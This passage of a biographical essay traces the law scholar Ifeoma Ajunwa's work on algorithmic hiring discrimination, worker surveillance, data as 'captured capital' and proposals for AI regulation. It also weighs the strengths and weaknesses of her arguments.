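Alex Miller had argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that algorithms are less biased than the people they replace, citing a study in which a screening program favored unconventional candidates more than human screeners did. The law professor Stephanie Bornstein had argued more cautiously that good software can suppress stereotypes. Ajunwa replies to both that such systems are too new for anyone to be sure, and that only long studies across several industries could settle the question. In any case, she says, the law governs human decisions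 regardless of whether humans are better than machines, and it should govern software too.

She adds that the choice between people and software is false, because people design the software. This is her weakest reply, since an employer with a thousand résumés still has to decide whether a recruiter or a program will read them first. She is more convincing on scale, because a program can reject thousands of applicants, far more than one prejudiced manager could. She also points out that a woman does not know about a job advertisement that Facebook never showed her, whereas anyone can read one in a newspaper.

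Ajunwa and Kleinberg are fairly close on the practical question. Software makes discrimination easier to detect if somebody keeps the data and is allowed to examine it. Kleinberg and his co-authors stress what an investigator could learn from the data, while Ajunwa stresses that employers had no general duty to make such an investigation possible.

### Testimony to Congress and the law since

Ajunwa took the argument to a wider audience in a *New York Times* essay in October 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *Beware Automated Hiring* (2019) quotes the essay's call for "new laws and mandates." On February 5, 2020, she testified at the House Committee on Education and Labor hearing "The Future of Work: Protecting Workers' Civil Rights in the Digital Age." She explained how artificial intelligence can bring racial bias into hiring and asked for legislation to protect workers' personal and genetic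 data. Later that year, she published an article under the hearing's title.

Congress did not pass the 2019 bill, and by late 2026 cities and states had gone further than the federal government. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers that use certain hiring tools publish yearly "bias audits" by race and sex, and Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them. The ACLU of Florida calls these audits incomplete, partly because the law covers only some tools. The NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union, objects that an employer may rely on figures pooled from several companies, even if it uses the tool differently from them. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which is close to what Ajunwa asked for. But at the federal level, President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate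 impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The order did not change Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

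## North Carolina, The Quantified Worker and Emory, 2021–2026

Ajunwa left Cornell in 2021, a year after getting tenure there, for the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill. UNC hired her with tenure and gave her an adjunct post at its business school. She founded UNC's AI Decision-Making Research Program. According to her 2021 CV, Microsoft gave the program an unrestricted grant of $690,000 that year, more than her whole five-year grant from the National Science Foundation.

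She held a Fulbright award, a US government grant for work abroad, in 2021–2022 to study how law could help technology entrepreneurs in Nigeria. The award interrupted her book, which she had expected to publish in 2022. In December 2022 she wrote in the *New York Times* that African countries had benefited little from the promises of technology billionaires such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jack Dorsey, and would benefit little until investors dealt with the lack of basic infrastructure.

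In January 2023 she testified before the EEOC for the second time, at a hearing on automated systems and employment discrimination. That July she moved to Emory as AI.Humanity Professor of Law and Ethics. Emory Law's *Faculty Scholarship* page describes her as one of four new professors hired under a plan to build up newly important subjects. She later took the Asa Griggs Candler chair. Her program, called "AI and the Law" in early biographies, became the AI and the Future of Work Program. Microsoft and the National Science Foundation help fund it.

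According to an older American Law Institute biography, Ajunwa became associate dean for projects and partnerships in January 2024. Emory Law's *Ifeoma Ajunwa* profile still gives her that title, but it is probably out of date. She is called the former associate dean by the Berkman Klein Center and the *Bio* on her website, both of which mention awards from 2026.

### Yale and other honors

While at UNC, Ajunwa was a visiting fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project. She was a resident fellow there in 2023–2024, according to Emory Law's *AI and the Future of Work Team*, and later became an affiliate. She is also a senior corresponding fellow at Yale's Center for Private Law.

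Her Yale master's degree in law (LL.M.) most likely dates from 2024. That year comes from AcademicJobs, a careers site that is not a strong source, but it is consistent with other sources. Her older American Law Institute biography omits the degree, and the author's note to *Artificial Intelligence, Afrofuturism, and Economic Justice*, published in September 2024, includes it.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts influential summaries of the law, elected her a member, probably in 2023. She is a Life Fellow of the American Bar Foundation, which does research on law. In 2026 she won Emory's Provost's Teaching Award for Excellence in Graduate and Professional Education. The National Law Review and Wickard also named her one of their top 50 legal innovators in academia, along with two Emory colleagues, Nicole Morris and Matthew Sag. IPIE lists her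 as a member of its Scientific Panel on AI and Economic Inclusion.

Ajunwa produced her second book, *The Oxford Handbook on Algorithmic Governance and the Law*, with the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl. Earlier biographies listed it as forthcoming in 2024 and then in 2025. Her website now lists it as published by Oxford University Press in 2025, while an almost identical biography from the Berkman Klein Center gives 2026. The press often puts handbook chapters online before it prints the book, which might explain the difference.

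### Automated video interviews

Ajunwa's "Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology," published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2022, is about a newer form of automated hiring. Phrenology was the nineteenth-century practice of judging character from the shape of the skull.

She described these interviews to Hendrix. An applicant who has passed the résumé screening sits alone in front of a camera and answers questions that appear on a screen, usually with a time limit for each. The system records the answers, and often a program then grades them. Many applicants she met while researching her book had assumed a person would watch the recording.

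Some programs have trouble with accents. One rated Southerners as unsure of themselves because it classified their tone at the ends of sentences as questioning. HireVue, whose outside audit Ajunwa had criticized, once claimed it could judge traits such as trustworthiness from a furrowed brow or tightened lips. The company says it has stopped analyzing faces, but no law prevents its competitors from analyzing them. Ajunwa relies on social psychologists' finding that people do not express emotions in one universal way. For instance, a big American smile might look suspicious to a Russian.

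The accent problem is probably easier to fix. Engineers can measure how often a program misunderstands Southerners and train it on more Southern speech. More data won't help a program detect honesty from eyebrows if eyebrows don't reveal honesty. The usual test for disparate impact could miss this flaw, since a program that scored eyebrows at random would pass men and women at about the same rate. Someone would have to check whether the scores predict job performance.

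Ajunwa thinks the Americans with Disabilities Act offers some protection. An autistic applicant may find it hard to keep looking at the camera, a person with a neurodegenerative disease may be unable to sit still, and a blind applicant can't read the questions. All three can ask for a reasonable accommodation, but an applicant who doesn't know that a program is scoring eye contact has little reason to ask. Illinois also restricts how companies collect and use face and voice prints. Ajunwa wants a federal law that covers every stage from résumé screening to the video interview.

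### *The Quantified Worker*

*The Quantified Worker* (2023) brings together most of Ajunwa's earlier research. About three chapters cover automated hiring, and others cover wellness programs, surveillance and working from home. The book opens with a day in the life of a worker whose sleep, meals and exercise become data.

Ajunwa uses "worker quantification" to mean reducing the worker, and not only the task, to measured data. She begins with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who developed "scientific management" around 1900. Taylor had managers watch a job, break it into steps, time them and teach everyone the most efficient method. A Taylorist in a warehouse would time a worker moving a box from a shelf to a cart. A modern employer can also count the worker's keystrokes and emails, track her location by GPS and, through a wellness program, learn how she sleeps at home.

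Ajunwa's surveillance article had described Henry Ford's investigators. Speaking to Ethan Zuckerman in Reimagining the Internet's *What’s the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, she added that they checked whether workers drank or gambled on their days off. She also traces wellness programs to the eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children. She said that people at one meeting at the insurer MetLife discussed life insurance for employees as a "trojan horse." Workers would take medical tests to qualify, and the company could then identify and dismiss those who were unfit.

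Ajunwa's historical account shows that the idea of measuring the whole worker is about a century old. She blames both cheaper technology and an ideology that sets no limits on work, even at home or on vacation.

Ajunwa argues that surveillance often fails to serve employers' own interests, because closely watched workers have less autonomy and can become less creative and productive. In her view, competition doesn't punish companies that overdo it because they copy each other. Once a new surveillance tool exists, managers fear falling behind without it and don't stop to ask whether it works. This explanation seems plausible for software that tracks mouse movements, but it is less convincing for UPS, whose truck sensors helped it deliver more packages with fewer drivers.

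#### Rawls and the remedies

Ajunwa takes her ethical standard from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the worst off would want rules that treat the worst off decently. By this standard, an employer buying hiring software should imagine being the applicant the software is most likely to harm, and ask how to reduce that harm.

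This is a useful exercise, but it doesn't settle as much as she suggests. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and he accepted inequalities that help the worst off. If a flawed program hired more former prisoners than human managers did, a follower of Rawls might well keep it. Finding out whether it did would take hiring data, so the argument still depends on audits.

In the book, Ajunwa repeats her calls for mandatory audits and for a "discrimination per se" claim, and adds a role for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Some vendors promise that their software will definitely reduce bias. She told Hendrix that the FTC could require an audit before such a product went on sale, with a clear statement of its limits. She had argued for FTC action in *Wired* in May 2023. Such action would help with the eyebrow problem, because the FTC could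 ask a vendor to prove its claims without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue.

She also wants a Worker Bill of Rights, which she had proposed to Congress. It would state what workers can refuse and limit surveillance, partly because constant monitoring can interfere with the legal right to organize a union.

Zuckerman liked that the book goes beyond criticism and proposes remedies. He asked whether quantification might turn out well under better rules. Ajunwa said that data could help people do their jobs, but that she considers the word "quantification" inherently negative because it means reducing human beings to numbers. This definition makes her position clearer but harder to test, since any use of data that benefits workers no longer counts as quantification. Hendrix found the end of the book both hopeful and "somewhat bleak," because Ajunwa quotes Martin Luther King Jr. on valuing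 people as highly as machines but also warns that work is heading for disaster.

### Captured capital

One idea from the book became a separate essay, *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. "Captured capital" is the data that employers take from workers, knowingly or not, as part of the employment bargain. Ajunwa calls it captured because workers can't easily refuse, and capital because employers can use or sell it. It may also help automate the job of the person who produced it.

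Her examples come from very different jobs. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling offensive text so that ChatGPT would learn to avoid it. A Hollywood background actor said she posed for a series of cameras that made a digital copy of her body and was not told how the studio would use it. Developers have trained many language programs on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal.

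Her Amazon example is weaker. Amazon patented a wristband that tracks warehouse workers' hands and guides them to the right bin, and it later introduced humanoid robots. Ajunwa concludes that employers want such wearables in order to train robots, but a patent doesn't show that Amazon used the wristband or that any robot learned from it.

#### Who owns the data

The essay considers several grounds for giving workers rights over this data. The philosopher John Locke held that people own what they make with their labor. Ajunwa finds this attractive but inadequate, because it would require putting a price on each person's contribution, and most data is valuable only in bulk. California law gives workers more practical rights, including the right to see their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of its sale. She also borrows the idea of an "information fiduciary" from the law professor Jack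 Balkin. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must look after another person's property with care and loyalty. Matthew Bodie, who had reviewed her surveillance article, has proposed treating employers as information fiduciaries.

The obvious objection is that employers usually own what they pay people to make. Under American copyright law, the employer counts as the author of work done within the scope of a job, and courts sometimes require employees to hand over patent rights as well. Ajunwa replies that these rules cover finished products, not the process of production. That distinction works fairly well for a warehouse worker's hand movements but badly for the Enron emails, which were finished pieces of writing produced on the job. Even where copyright doesn't apply, the data doesn't necessarily belong to the worker and may belong to nobody.

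#### Three ways to pay workers back

Ajunwa's first proposal treats data as a stake in the company. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to bargain over what the firm collects and how it uses the data. In a warehouse, the council could accept wristbands for preventing injuries but refuse to let the company use the recordings to train robots. This approach avoids the question of who owns the data. But critics of such schemes point out that directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first, and Ajunwa worries that councils might lack expertise and settle for quick money.

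Her second proposal is collective licensing. One example is the agreement that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed in January 2024 with Replica Studios, which makes artificial voices for video games. The agreement requires an actor's consent, sets minimum pay and lets actors keep their voices out of new projects. Ajunwa prefers collective licensing to individual sales because someone desperate might sell their data for five dollars, she told Zuckerman. But most workers have no union like SAG-AFTRA, and few unions work across borders.

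The third is a guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to automation. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, would ask its members to tax companies that plan to automate, and might run the resulting fund with the World Bank. The fund could operate somewhat like an existing one that finances vaccination with pledges from governments. Ajunwa admits that the proposal would be hard to get adopted. Taxing companies that plan to automate would also encourage them to keep quiet about their plans.

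The guaranteed income doesn't really depend on Ajunwa's theory. A displaced worker needs money whether or not the machine learned from her, and Ajunwa bases this proposal on a right to a livelihood, not on the value of data. The guaranteed income is also the only one of the three proposals designed from the start to reach workers everywhere. Ajunwa notes that American employment law often doesn't apply abroad, citing a 1991 Supreme Court decision that Title VII did not protect a man working in Saudi Arabia. Congress extended protection that same year to American citizens working abroad for American companies, but not to foreign workers such as a Kenyan in Nairobi.

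The essay mentions Microsoft as another client of Sama, the firm that employed the Kenyan labelers for OpenAI. Ajunwa was evidently willing to mention Microsoft in an unflattering context despite its grants.

### From the workplace to AI governance

By 2024, Ajunwa had begun to write about AI beyond employment. In her Georgetown article on Afrofuturism, a movement that imagines the future through Black history and culture, she uses fiction to ask who should bear the costs of new technology. She draws on N. K. Jemisin's "The Ones Who Stay and Fight," a reply to Ursula Le Guin's story about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. Ajunwa argues against treating some people as a necessary sacrifice. She compares Black workers to the canary in the mine, because their injuries warn of danger to everyone, and cites the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person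 through other people.

In June 2025, she applied the idea of quantification to clinicians in "Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance," published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. She and two coauthors warn that AI models trained on clinicians' data could be used to monitor them. For example, a hospital might introduce a program to suggest diagnoses and later use it to score each doctor's decisions. Doctors have more bargaining power than warehouse workers, but they may be in a similar position if the hospital controls the records.

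Her broadest proposal is "The Artificial Intelligence Commission" (2026), also in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. She drafted sample language for an Artificial Intelligence Act that would create a federal commission. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the commission would work with other agencies but have "final authority over all A.I. related concerns."

If a company's advertising exaggerated the accuracy of an interview program that marked down disabled applicants, the FTC could now investigate the advertising and the EEOC the discrimination. Ajunwa had told Hendrix that agencies try not to intrude on each other's work, and a commission with final authority could decide which should act. But an administration that disliked AI regulation would find it easier to weaken one commission than several agencies. Ajunwa had worried about political interference at the EEOC when she proposed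 certifying hiring software.

#### Liability and rules made in advance

In October 2026 Ajunwa explained this change of scale to the *Harvard Gazette* in *Where better than universities?* (Boles, 2026). She said lawyers first worried about AI as a "black box." A court normally needs to know what caused a harm before it can hold someone liable, and the cause is hard to establish if nobody can explain the program's decision. Lawyers then asked who was responsible when AI came between a landlord and a tenant or an employer and an applicant. Ajunwa thinks liability still matters, especially now that AI agents can act on their own and "run amok," but she wants a wider debate about which uses to allow.

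She complained that American law is "obsessed" with *ex post* enforcement, or lawsuits after the harm, and wants more *ex ante* regulation, or rules that apply before it. Her own work includes both, since discrimination per se works after the fact, while an FTC audit could keep a bad program off the market. *Ex ante* rules suit automated hiring better because rejected applicants rarely have the evidence to sue, but regulators have to predict what will go wrong. In 2023 she had warned against rushing into rules that could be out of date within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with having rules ready before they are needed.

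She also wants AI governance to include education and the norms of the people who design the systems. These could take effect sooner than legislation from Congress, though designers who ignore a norm face no penalty.

#### "AI realist"

Ajunwa calls herself an "AI realist." She told Hendrix that AI is here to stay and that its effects don't have to be disastrous, but that they were heading that way without regulation. She still held much the same view in November 2026, when she warned against "AI fatalism" in an interview with Manins for *Emory Law takes leading role in AI-centric legal education* (2026). She said law schools in particular have to move people away from feeling frightened or overwhelmed.

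Emory had started a formal concentration in AI and the law that fall, with Ajunwa, Morris and Sag among its leaders. It teaches students to use the technology and to deal with the ethical problems it raises. Few American law schools offer one, although Georgia State, also in Atlanta, does. Students have a practical reason to take it, because large law firms are adopting generative AI. In a Best Lawyers survey that Manins cites, the share of firms with at least 150 lawyers that had fully adopted it across several practice areas rose from 23 to 56 percent in a year.

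Ajunwa is now writing an article on AI in the legal profession and legal education. She is also working on a book about AI in Africa and co-writing another about why men and women adopt AI at different rates.
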